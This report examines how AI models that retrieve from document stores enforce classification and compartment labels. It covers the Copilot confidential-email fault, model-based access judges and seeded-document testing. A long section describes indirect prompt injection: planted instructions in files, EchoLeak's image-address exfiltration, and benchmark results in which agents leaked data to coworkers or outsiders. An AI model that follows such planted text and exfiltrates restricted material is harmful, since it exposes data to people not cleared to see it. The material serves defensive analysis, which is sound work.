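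Suppose, for example, that a 6,000-word report has 40 paragraphs of 150 words each. Paragraph 21 is Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, and the other 39 are Top Secret ALDER. The software cuts the report into 24 chunks of up to 300 words. Each chunk after the first repeats the last 50 words of the previous one, so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some context.

If every chunk takes the document's overall label, Kim can't read any of the report. If each chunk takes the label that dominates its own paragraphs, Kim is denied only the two chunks that contain parts of paragraph 21. Those chunks hold the paragraph's 150 words and 300 words of permitted text that appear in no other chunk. Splitting the report at paragraph boundaries would withhold only the 150 words, but a short paragraph is often hard to understand alone, and its embedding may represent its subject poorly.

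A long paragraph may fill two chunks, and only the first will contain the code, so the software has to copy the marking to the second. The 50 words repeated between chunks may also come from a paragraph with a higher label. Some systems add the document's title or a short summary to every chunk to improve the search. If the summary mentions the contents of paragraph 21, it puts BIRCH material into all 24 chunks, even though the paragraph labels are correct.

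A document's overall marking can also be higher than the marking on any of its paragraphs. An author may mark every paragraph unclassified but the whole document Secret, because the paragraphs together reveal something that none reveals alone. An index that copied only the paragraph markings would treat the entire document as unclassified. Software can detect this by comparing the overall marking with the combined paragraph markings. If the overall marking is higher, every chunk should carry it.

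### When the combination is classified

The rule behind this case is compilation, which NASA's regulations restate in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013). Items that are individually unclassified may be classified together if they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items. The rule mentions only unclassified items, but a set of Secret items can become Top Secret by much the same reasoning, because the levels depend on the harm that disclosure would cause.

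Suppose the store also contains four unclassified documents:

- a harbour notice closing berth 6 for three nights in March
- a contract for a crane that can lift 70 tonnes
- an order closing the road from the port to an air base on the same nights
- a newsletter reporting that an air defence battalion has packed its equipment for a move

Suppose officials have classified the battalion's deployment as Top Secret BIRCH. Kim asks why berth 6 is closing. The assistant retrieves all four documents, each of which Kim is allowed to read, and replies that the battalion is probably arriving by sea and moving to the air base. Kim is not allowed to read that answer because it reveals the classified deployment.

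The access check approved each document correctly. Combining the four labels in the usual way gives "unclassified", so the system would also let Kim email the answer over an ordinary network. The usual calculation gives only a minimum:

label(answer) ≥ the lowest label that dominates label(*d*₁), …, label(*dₙ*)

A per-document check evaluates one document *d* at a time, but the secret here is a relationship among four documents. No label on the harbour notice can express "unclassified, except beside the newsletter". Checking every combination in advance isn't feasible either, because a store of 10,000 chunks has about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion groups of four.

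Patient analysts have always been able to do this by hand. A RAG assistant makes it routine, because its search is designed to gather related passages from different places and its model to connect them. Wallin raised a version of this problem when he warned that faster declassification could let adversaries piece together secrets from separately released data.

One partial remedy is to classify the items that reveal the secret. A critique hosted by the Federation of American Scientists argues that this is correct in many supposed cases of compilation, and that officials should ideally do it when they first write a programme's classification guidance. If the newsletter were Top Secret BIRCH, an ordinary access check would keep it from Kim. But this only works for items the government controls and hasn't already published. Ships' captains need the harbour notice. Classifying everything that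 might contribute to a secret would also add to the over-classification that ACME is supposed to reduce.

Officials could also write known combinations into the guidance as rules that software can apply. For example, any text that gives both a unit's identity and its arrival date might need a BIRCH label. In a University of Idaho thesis, Amack proposed automating derivative classification for content that computers generate dynamically, and noted that classification guides can conflict. A single reference such as ACME might at least expose those conflicts. But such rules can only catch combinations that somebody has anticipated, and the software still has to recognise a unit's identity when the text doesn't name the unit.

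The rules would also have to cover a series of answers, because Kim could ask about the berth on Monday and the battalion on Thursday, then make the connection without help. A system that kept a record of what it had shown Kim could refuse the document that completes a known combination, but Kim might infer from the refusal that the document matters. For sensitive subjects, an agency could have a reviewer with the right approvals check synthesised answers before release, or have the assistant return separate passages without connecting them. Kim could still work out the connection from the passages, but the assistant wouldn't make it for everyone who asks.

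### Models that decide who may read

If labels are this unreliable, one alternative is to have a language model judge access from the meaning of the text. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for companies. Administrators describe each role in ordinary language. When a user asks a question, a model works out which roles might reasonably ask it, then checks whether the user's role is among them. The system adds that role to the search query and compares the draft answer with the retrieved text. The model then judges whether the answer suits the user's role.

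Company documents are private, so Lorenzo and colleagues tested the system on 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which only certain classes of character can cast each spell. A wizard may ask about Fireball, for example, but not Cure Wounds. The test had 389 questions, of which the system was supposed to block 261 and allow 128. They compared the system with a static filter that matched the user's role exactly against tags on each spell, then passed the permitted spells to a model.

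The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked questions that deserved it) with recall (the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for ARBITER's best model, Qwen2.5-14B. The counts in the last two columns are approximate and come from the reported precision and recall. The bottom row is a hypothetical system that refuses every question.

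| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Forbidden questions let through (of 261) | Permitted questions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 85% | 0.89 | About 23 | About 35 |
| Static filter | 91% | 0.93 | About 5 | About 32 |
| Refusing everything | 67% | 0.80 | 0 | 128 |

Across the four models tested, the static filter's F1 was 0.93 to 0.94. ARBITER's was only slightly lower, at 0.89, but it let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the filter. F1 overstates how well every method performed, because most of the questions were forbidden and even a useless system scores 0.80.

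The comparison probably also understates how well the static filter works. Some of its errors occurred because the search missed a permitted spell. In others, the filter correctly withheld a document, but the model answered from its own knowledge of a famous game, which would rarely happen with classified reports. Lorenzo and colleagues concede that the remaining gap may rule out using such systems for classified documents. They didn't measure how long the extra model calls take.

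ARBITER's advantage is that an administrator can change a role by rewriting a paragraph. That might suit a company with few labels and only moderately sensitive information. But an agency already needs an exact rule for compartments, and a subset test applies it without error.

In *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to make a narrower decision about whether a question was safe to send to an outside model. It did not control which documents a user could read. The setting was a Korean carmaker whose engineers' questions can reveal unreleased designs. They trained the model on 2,340 example questions and tested it on 294 others, 191 of them sensitive.

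When the sensitive questions named a project, the filter caught 99.01% of them (100 of 101). Across all sensitive questions, including those that didn't name a project, recall fell to 74.35% (142 of 191). The filter therefore caught only 42 of the 90 sensitive questions that didn't name a project. One such question was about why engineers needed to move a door bracket, which reveals a design weakness without naming the car.

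A human expert did hardly better on the full set, with a recall of 76.44%. The task may be more to blame than the model, because the wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is sensitive, as with Kim's question about berth 6. A filter can also work less well in some languages than in others. Liu and colleagues describe one that blocked attempts to extract personal details in English but left 7.5% leakage on Arabic queries and 17.5% on Swahili ones.

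### The case for a fixed gate

*Privacy Conductor*, by contrast, keeps the access decision out of the model. Its gate applies a policy written by people and is deterministic, so it always gives the same decision for the same inputs. In the test, 24 imaginary people at a clinic each requested all 105 documents, and the gate matched the written policy on all 2,520 requests. The test checked only whether the software followed its rules, which it should do by design, and not whether the rules were good.

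The more informative experiment replaced the human labels with labels from AI models and left the gate unchanged. Six models, tested in seven configurations, assigned the correct sensitivity category to 78–86% of documents. They were less reliable at listing the roles allowed to read each document, getting the list exactly right for 23–80%. As a result, the gate released documents in 9 to 64 cases where the human policy forbade it, and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 requests it should have allowed.

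The models were also inconsistent. When they labeled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. Taking a majority vote across the runs didn't reliably help. For one model, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any of the five individual runs.

The paper's explanation is that a document's content is good evidence of its sensitivity but doesn't determine who should receive it. For example, the text of a medical record can show that it concerns mental health, but the clinic decides which nurses to trust with it. Need-to-know is a similar decision. You can't tell from a report on the port whether Kim still works on the port, so a more capable model would still need Kim's assignment record, even if it read the report better.

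The experiment bears fairly directly on ACME. Suggesting a classification level resembles the task the models did tolerably well, while assigning compartments or access groups resembles the one they often failed. Even on the first task, the models had an error rate of 14–22%, which would mean errors on 20 to 31 million pages if it applied to the Pentagon's backlog. That rate may not apply, because classification guides are more detailed than the experiment's instructions and newer models may be more accurate.

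The evidence for the gate has limits. All 105 documents were synthetic, and the labels came from limited expert annotation, so some of the models' apparent errors might be ordinary differences of opinion, though that doesn't explain why the same model gave conflicting answers. People must also still write the gate's policies, and Byrnes found at Sandia that their access decisions were often subjective. The gate would enforce even careless decisions, but it would do so consistently, and an official who found a mistake could trace it to a particular label and correct it.

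### Drafting and checking labels

A model can still save people a lot of labeling work when people make the final decisions. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* describes a tool that compares a new record with earlier ones and suggests a level and markings as the author writes. If the author disagrees, the record goes to security staff and original classifiers, and the tool incorporates their decision. *Privacy Conductor* proposes a similar division of work, in which a model drafts descriptive labels and an authority approves the fields that control access, but leaves testing it to future research.

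A model could also look for suspect labels in an existing store. It might flag a Secret chunk that closely resembles several ALDER-BIRCH ones, or a report whose markings conflict with its classification guide. Running the model several times would help identify documents that a person should read, namely those on which the runs disagree. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since the model can make the same mistake each time.

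Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chunks in the example store have wrong labels. A model that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones would flag 180 mislabeled chunks and 490 correctly labeled ones. Reviewers would have to read 670 chunks instead of 10,000. The other 20 mislabeled chunks would stay in the index, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged chunks.

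Until a reviewer decides, the software could let a flag restrict access but never widen it. If the model flags the Norvane report as possibly missing its BIRCH marking, the system would withhold the report from Kim. If the model flags the port inspection as possibly over-classified, the inspection would stay closed until an official lowered its label. A false alarm could then delay Kim's work but couldn't disclose anything.

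The checking model has to read the whole store, including material that few people are allowed to see. An explanation such as "this resembles the BIRCH reports on Norvane" is therefore classified too, and the system should send it only to a reviewer with BIRCH approval.

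## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats. In early 2026, its chat feature spent several weeks summarising emails that users had labelled confidential, even in organisations whose administrators had set a policy to prevent this. The labels were correct, but the software did not enforce them in two email folders.

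Copilot is one of the most widely used systems of this kind. Customers were paying for more than 30 million licences by summer 2026, according to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

### What went wrong

Microsoft tracks the fault as CW1226324. The policy that failed had covered emails for only months. Microsoft extended it from files to emails between June and September 2025, according to a copy of the company's notice in itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025).

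Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft logged it on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. In its first alert to customers, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention that a data protection policy had failed. The alert went largely unnoticed until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported it two weeks later. By 20 February, the fix had reached most of the affected environments, according to TechInformed, and Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

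Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, so the policy itself was probably sound, and some route to those two folders must have bypassed the check.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. The company later gave 21 January as the start date, but The Stack points out that this could be when the fault began or when somebody first complained. If it was the date of the first complaint, the check might never have worked in those folders. Tony Redmond, who runs Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, asked for a post-incident report that would settle this. He also noted that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so the folder should have been easy to test.

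### Permission to read and permission to process

Copilot is supposed to apply two rules before it uses a document. The first is that it can show people only items they already have permission to open, because every question, according to Microsoft's documentation, runs in the security context of the person who asked it.

The second rule is about the assistant. An organisation can attach a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, to an email or file. It can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy listing the labels whose contents Copilot must not process. The user can still open one of these emails in Outlook, but Copilot may only cite it, without using its text. Together, the rules are:

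Copilot may use the text of *d* to answer *u* only if *u* may read *d* and Copilot may process *d*

CW1226324 broke the second condition but apparently not the first.

Encryption can also restrict Copilot, but it was little help in this case. An encrypted item lists what each reader may do with it, and Copilot summarises it only for a user who has the EXTRACT right, which is permission to copy text. But whoever encrypts an item always has every right to it, so Microsoft warns that Copilot can always return the content to that user. Sent Items and Drafts consist mostly of emails that the user wrote, so ordinary encryption did not stop Copilot from summarising those emails when the policy failed. Microsoft also offers a stronger form, Double Key Encryption, which Copilot can't read.

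Microsoft said publicly that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the users had written the emails, which were in their own folders. Microsoft also said that "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept because the exclusion policy had no effect on two folders. Perhaps Microsoft meant that nobody's settings had changed.

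But an organisation that excludes a label from Copilot already knows that its staff can read the emails. It may have promised a client that certain material won't pass through an AI service, or it may not have approved the service for that material. The statement doesn't address either concern.

It also doesn't explain what happened to the summaries. A user could have pasted one into a new email, and Outlook often leaves the user to choose the label for a message that contains Copilot's text. Confidential text may also have remained in saved conversations, since organisations can search Copilot's past questions and answers with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches. Microsoft didn't respond when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had leaked beyond trust boundaries within organisations.

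In an agency, the second rule is much like the dominance test, but applied to the assistant instead of the user. If the agency has approved an assistant only for Secret material, the assistant must not process a Top Secret report, even for Ortiz, who is allowed to read it. A log showing that Ortiz had the right entitlement wouldn't reveal the violation.

### Why labels behave differently across applications

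Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* says that label behaviour "varies slightly across Microsoft 365 apps". One reason is that no single enforcement point covers all of Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each application must check whether an exclusion policy exists and which labels it covers. Word can therefore apply a policy correctly while Copilot Chat fails to apply it.

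Whether the policy works also depends on how the software looks up a file's label. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot used to find the label through the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, so the policy didn't work for files on a laptop's own disk. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced a change that lets the application supply the label directly, wherever the file is stored.

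A separate label setting has had similar gaps. In 2024 it stopped Office applications from sending a document's contents to Copilot, but Copilot's chat application could still find and use the document, according to Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services*. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced in May 2026 that the setting would cover more platforms and every feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

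Microsoft's documentation lists other exceptions, including these:

| Content | What the documentation says |
|---|---|
| Emails sent before 1 January 2025 | The exclusion policy doesn't cover them |
| Calendar invitations | The exclusion policy doesn't cover them, and a label protects the text but not the date, time or recipients |
| Files that a user uploads with a question | The exclusion policy doesn't scan them |
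| Messages in a Teams channel whose team is labeled Confidential | They don't inherit the team's label |
| An encrypted document open in the Edge browser | Copilot can use it without the EXTRACT right, unless the organisation also uses DLP in Edge |
| Data from outside sources, through plugins or connectors | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels |

The most serious exception for need-to-know is Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, where several people see the reply. It checks only the permissions of the person asking, and Microsoft acknowledges that it could therefore summarise a document that some members of the channel aren't allowed to open. This means it can break the reading rule while working as designed, whereas CW1226324 broke only the processing rule. Channel Agent also doesn't apply the exclusion policy. The person asking gets a warning,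 and administrators can turn the agent off.

Labeling new text is another difficulty for an agency with compartments. Microsoft ranks labels by priority, and text that an assistant creates from several sources takes the highest-priority label among them. If ALDER and BIRCH were two labels in that ranking, an answer drawn from one document of each kind would carry only one of them, although dominance requires both. Creating a third label for the combination wouldn't be enough, because the software chooses among the sources' labels and neither source has the third.

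### Oversharing

Even when both rules work, an employee can still get a document that nobody meant to share with them, because permissions are broader than the organisation intended. This is called oversharing. For example, a manager may have shared a site with the whole company to save time, or a group may still include people who changed jobs years ago. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in adopting Copilot, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026).

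The joke is a sketch about an employee who asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many real cases of AI agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. Zenity sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and John gives no count of the cases.

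Bargury's explanation is still convincing. Finding a badly protected file by hand might take an employee many hours, and most people would give up. Organisations came to rely on that difficulty without deciding to. Redmond describes permissions at Copilot's launch in March 2023 as "an unmanaged jungle", where much of the security came from files being hard to find. An assistant removes that protection because it can search everything the user can open.

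Oversharing in an agency violates need-to-know in a way that a permission check can't detect. The Army's command-and-control prototype was an extreme case.

Microsoft offers a stopgap called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot while administrators correct the permissions. Until they do, anyone who already had access to the files can still open them without Copilot.

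### The NHS and US government clouds

England's National Health Service is the only public body that news reports connect with CW1226324 by name. In *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, McMahon reported for the BBC that Microsoft's notice appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff, and that part of the dashboard implied the fault had affected the service. The NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot processed would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed. This reply, like Microsoft's statement, concerns who could read the emails. It leaves open whether Copilot processed confidential emails about patients for the staff who had written them.

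It is unknown whether the fault affected US government customers, for whom Microsoft runs separate clouds called GCC, GCC High and DoD. Microsoft (2025) lists the email exclusion rule as available in all three from September 2025. Microsoft's roadmap lists Copilot Chat as available in GCC High from December, a month before the first complaints. Agencies in GCC High could therefore have been using both when the fault appeared.

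That shows only that they could have been exposed to it. Microsoft said it had deployed the repair "worldwide for enterprise customers", but that doesn't establish whether the government clouds were affected, because its release schedules often use "worldwide" for the commercial cloud and list the government clouds separately. To find out, an agency that used Copilot at the time would have to ask Microsoft or search its own records. The ordinary audit log wouldn't be enough, since it records that Copilot searched but not the question or the answer, which the agency would need eDiscovery to retrieve. None of this is evidence about classified networks, which are separate from these three clouds.

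### Testing with seeded documents

Redmond tested the fix by sending an email about an invented "Project Bunny" with the Confidential label, then asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. An agency could run similar tests systematically by seeding its store with documents that each contain one invented fact. The documents should be harmless, so that a failed test discloses nothing sensitive. If only one document says "the Norvane crane is painted violet", an answer that mentions a violet crane shows which document leaked.

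CW1226324 affected two folders in one product, so the agency would need a seeded document for every label in every folder, and would have to ask about it from every application. Four labels, five locations and five applications give 100 combinations, although some won't exist in practice. A script can run them all overnight. Each document needs at least three kinds of test:

- **A user who may read it, with a label that Copilot may process.** Copilot should give the fact.
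- **A user who may read it, with a label that Copilot may not process.** Copilot may cite the document but must not give the fact.
- **A user who may not read it.** Copilot must give neither the fact nor the title, and its reply should be the same as if the document didn't exist.

The test that should succeed is easy to leave out, but without it the agency could mistake a broken search for a secure one. The agency should also ask each question in several wordings, because a search may miss a document under one wording and find it under another. The test set should include the cases in Microsoft's list of exceptions, so that the agency knows which gaps are still open.

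The agency has to repeat the tests because the software keeps changing. The release notes for 4 November cover a single week of updates (Microsoft, 2026), and new features go to some of an organisation's users before the rest. Testing from one account could therefore miss a fault. If an update has reached a random 10% of users, one test account has a 10% chance of having it, but the chance that at least one of 20 accounts has it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Updates also reach the commercial and government clouds on different dates. According to Microsoft, a standard message telling users that a policy has restricted some content arrived in the commercial cloud on 15 July 2026, in GCC on 20 July, and in GCC High and DoD on 23 July. A test in the commercial cloud is therefore weak evidence of how an agency's own version behaves.

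Daily tests would be safer still, since a supplier can change its servers without notice. Thirteen days passed between the first complaints about CW1226324 and Microsoft's alert. A nightly test that included Sent Items would probably have caught the fault within a day of it reaching a test account. After changing its own policy, the agency should wait before testing, because changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

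Seeded documents can't reveal oversharing, because the agency sets their permissions deliberately. To find it, testers could log in with a new employee's permissions and ask about real subjects that should be off limits to that employee, such as salaries or current investigations. The testers would need approval to see whatever they find.

When a test fails, an agency has to wait for Microsoft to fix the code. Until then, it can turn Copilot off or hide the affected material from it. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the BBC that organisations would normally switch off a feature like this and wait for their controls to catch up, but that the pressure to adopt AI makes this nearly impossible. An agency should therefore decide before deployment who has the authority to switch Copilot off and which test failures require it.

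## Planted instructions in ingested files

In indirect prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in a file or message that it reads. Anyone who can add files to an agency's document store can plant such instructions for its assistant. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its own rules (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). A correct access filter doesn't stop it, because the user has permission to read every document involved.

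### How a planted file crosses compartments

Suppose somebody without BIRCH approval adds a file to the Secret collection, which both Kim and Ortiz can read. The file looks like a working note about the port, but also contains an instruction to look up the shipping company Norvane and save the findings in the team's shared folder.

If Kim's question retrieves the note, the assistant searches with Kim's entitlement and finds no BIRCH material. But when Ortiz asks about the port, the search returns the same note and the model follows the instruction. The search service checks Ortiz's entitlement and correctly returns the ALDER-BIRCH report on Norvane. The assistant then saves a summary in a folder that Kim can open.

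No access check failed. The log shows Ortiz's account reading two permitted documents and writing one file. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack indirect because the instruction reaches the model through outside data. Here the instruction is in a Secret file that Ortiz is allowed to read, so the search filter does not remove it. Bell and LaPadula's rule about writing would have stopped the account from writing the file, but a search filter enforces only their rule about reading.

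The attack depends on three conditions, which *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes in similar terms:

- untrusted text in the model's context
- access to restricted material
- an outlet, meaning some way for the material to reach a person who may not read it

Removing any one of them prevents the disclosure. An access filter limits the restricted material to what the current user may read, and Ortiz may read the whole example store.

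The planted file also has to rank high enough for the search to return it, but this is a weak obstacle. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested the whole process and found that planted text reliably came up for natural questions, even in a collection full of harmless documents on the subject. An insider has the further advantage of knowing what colleagues are working on.

### What gating removes

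Arceo and Narsing's *Securing the Agent* provides the clearest measurements of what an access filter can do against injection. The paper uses GPT-4o mini and three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping subjects.

They varied retrieval gating and orchestration. Retrieval gating is an attribute-based access check on search results. Orchestration is the loop in which the model requests a search, software runs it, and the results go back to the model. This loop ran either in the user's application (client-side) or on the server.

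Each of the four combinations received 300 questions that asked for another tenant's documents and 90 injection probes designed to override the system's rules in various ways.

| Orchestration | Gating | Cross-tenant questions that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Client-side | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server-side | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
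| Server-side | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Gating accounted for the entire difference in these results. Server-side orchestration guards against a tampered client application, which could skip the gated search and call an ungated one. When the loop runs on the server, users can't change how the system searches. Running it there added about three seconds per answer, and the access check added about 19 milliseconds.

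Post-filtering lost many permitted results here too. In a separate test, the search found 100% of the relevant chunks in a store of 100 chunks, but 0.2% in a store of 50,000.

The injected instructions seem to have contributed little to the leaks. Without gating, the injection probes leaked less often than plain questions did, and Arceo and Narsing attribute those leaks to ordinary relevance ranking. The zeros in the gated rows show that no wording can change the filter's decision, since the filter doesn't read the request.

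But a hostile tenant typed these probes from its own account rather than planting them in a document, so every request carried the attacker's limited access. In the Ortiz case, the request carries Ortiz's access and the filter approves it. Arceo and Narsing conclude that their defence resists injection however the model behaves. That is true of what the search returns, but not of what the assistant then does with it. They themselves assume that the model may leak any text in its context, which in Ortiz's case would include BIRCH text.

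Gating therefore stops Kim from extracting BIRCH material with a clever question, and it makes the planted note almost useless when Kim's own question retrieves it. With server-side orchestration, it also stops a tampered application from bypassing the check. It doesn't help when someone with more access than the attacker retrieves the attacker's text.

### When a privileged user asks

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same situation as Ortiz's. Their imaginary company had a public table of employee data and a private one containing Social Security numbers. One AI agent coordinated the work, another queried the database, and a third sent emails. The database agent could use the private table only for a privileged user. The attacker couldn't read that table but could put text into a field of the public one.

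A privileged user then asked a harmless question, such as which department somebody worked in. The attack counted as a success only if the Social Security numbers reached the attacker's email address. Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per model, testing ten attacks both with and without the attacker knowing how the database was organised.

| Model | Questions per successful attack, attacker knows the database | Attacker doesn't know it |
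|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500, or no successes | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

The ranges cover three sizes of database, which made little difference. Keeping the organisation of the database secret didn't help much either.

Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data. When the email agent was removed and the planted text instead asked for a copy in the public table, the model complied about once in every 78 to 500 questions. Naik and colleagues suggest that training against phishing may have made it resist requests involving email addresses in particular. In an agency, a table that colleagues can read is probably the more realistic route for a leak.

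A strong model also gave little protection when a weaker one read the data first. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini as the database agent, an attack succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, so the coordinator never received the suspicious original wording. The same could happen in a store where a small model summarises files at ingestion and a stronger one answers questions from the summaries.

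Even at the lowest rates, a leak becomes likely over many queries. If privileged users together ask 100 questions a day that retrieve the planted text, and one in 500 leads to a leak, the chance of at least one leak within five days is about 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

Those were 2025 models, and some newer ones do much better. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models on finance, consulting and legal tasks in shared workspaces with 115 to 328 files. The attacker was an insider who could add files and knew a few keywords about the victim's task. On average, the models read the planted text in 89% of runs and the attack succeeded in 23%, or about a quarter of the runs in which they read it. The success rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 67% for GLM 5.3 Flash.

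The intended recipient also mattered. Yang and colleagues compared attempts to send protected information outside the organisation with attempts to put it in a shared folder or calendar, where an unauthorised coworker could read it.

| Model | Successful leaks to outsiders | Successful leaks to coworkers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 14 (7%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 of 14 (21%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
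| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 of 14 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

The models often identified an email to an outsider as theft, but they treated saving a file to a shared folder as a normal part of the job. Even Claude Opus 5, which had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks, once saved its final answer in a shared folder because of an instruction in a planted working note.

These percentages are rough because each model attempted each attack only once, and all three models leaked more in this comparison than in the main test. But the gap between outsiders and coworkers is large for every model, which is a problem for compartments. Kim is a coworker with a Top Secret clearance, so a model may treat Kim as an acceptable recipient of BIRCH material.

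### Where restricted material can go

If the assistant can only show its answer to Ortiz, planted text can mislead Ortiz but can't disclose anything to Kim. That condition fails if the display loads content from outside servers, as happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security discovered in January 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, that text could make it put confidential data into the address of an image, which the chat window would automatically request from the attacker's server. The data could leak this way even though Copilot couldn't send email and the employee didn't click anything.

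INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details, and said that nobody had exploited it.

Reading the assistant's answers wouldn't reveal most leaks caused by planted instructions. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports 480 test runs in which 95% of the successful attacks sent the data only through network requests, while the visible answer stayed harmless. An agency therefore has to restrict the network requests the assistant and its display can make.

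Information can also leak through a more ordinary outlet, a shared report. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes two people writing a document together. Suppose Kim hides an instruction in the draft. When Ortiz asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it draws on documents that only Ortiz may read, and Kim then reads the result. Ortiz could check the text first, but the assistant might disguise a confidential number as, for example, the date of a proposed meeting. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often this would work.

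They propose that a document may enter the context only if everyone who will receive the output is allowed to read that document, much like the rule that Sibo Liu's personal assistant applied to the people in a conversation. For a report that Ortiz is writing with Kim, the assistant could use only the 9,000 chunks whose labels Kim's entitlement dominates. This works even if nobody recognises the planted text. But the software must know the recipients before it searches, and must get the list from the report's permissions, not from the model. The rule doesn't cover someone who joins the folder later. It also stops Ortiz from using BIRCH material as background for deciding what to tell Kim. Label tracking might allow that use.

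Email and other tool calls are more dangerous because the assistant can complete them before anyone reviews them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included attacks that redirected privileged legal messages to unauthorised recipients. These attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant, and 10% to 13% of attacks succeeded across all the indirect attacks in that part of the test. Approving each message would let Ortiz catch a wrong address, but probably not a number disguised as a date.

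Many assistants keep notes between sessions, known as memory, so a saved summary that contains a planted instruction can cause harm in later sessions. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, exposed agents to a planted rule during a task, checked whether they had stored it, removed the source, and started a new session with an ordinary task. Across four combinations of agent and model, the stored rule changed the agent's decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In an average of 56% of cases, the agent also finished its task without any visible sign of trouble.

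These rates cover only cases in which the agent had stored the rule, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention. The experiment measured altered decisions, such as naming the wrong recipient for a payment, rather than disclosure across compartments. But a stored instruction to copy findings to a shared folder could work the same way. The assistant might save it while Ortiz is reading Secret files and follow it weeks later in a BIRCH session. An agency that finds a planted file therefore has to delete the file and search the assistant's saved notes.

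Shared memory can leak information without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose assistant saves one member's methods in a common playbook. When another member asks what the group is doing, the assistant may reveal unpublished work. A safer design would keep a separate memory for each user and give each saved note a label that dominates the labels of all the text in the assistant's context when it wrote the note.

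### What an isolated network prevents

A classified network with no internet connection blocks the route EchoLeak used. An outsider can't email a planted file directly to Ortiz, and an image request can't reach an outside server. LLNL advises its staff to run language models in a container that restricts their access to data and networks, including by blocking outbound internet connections.

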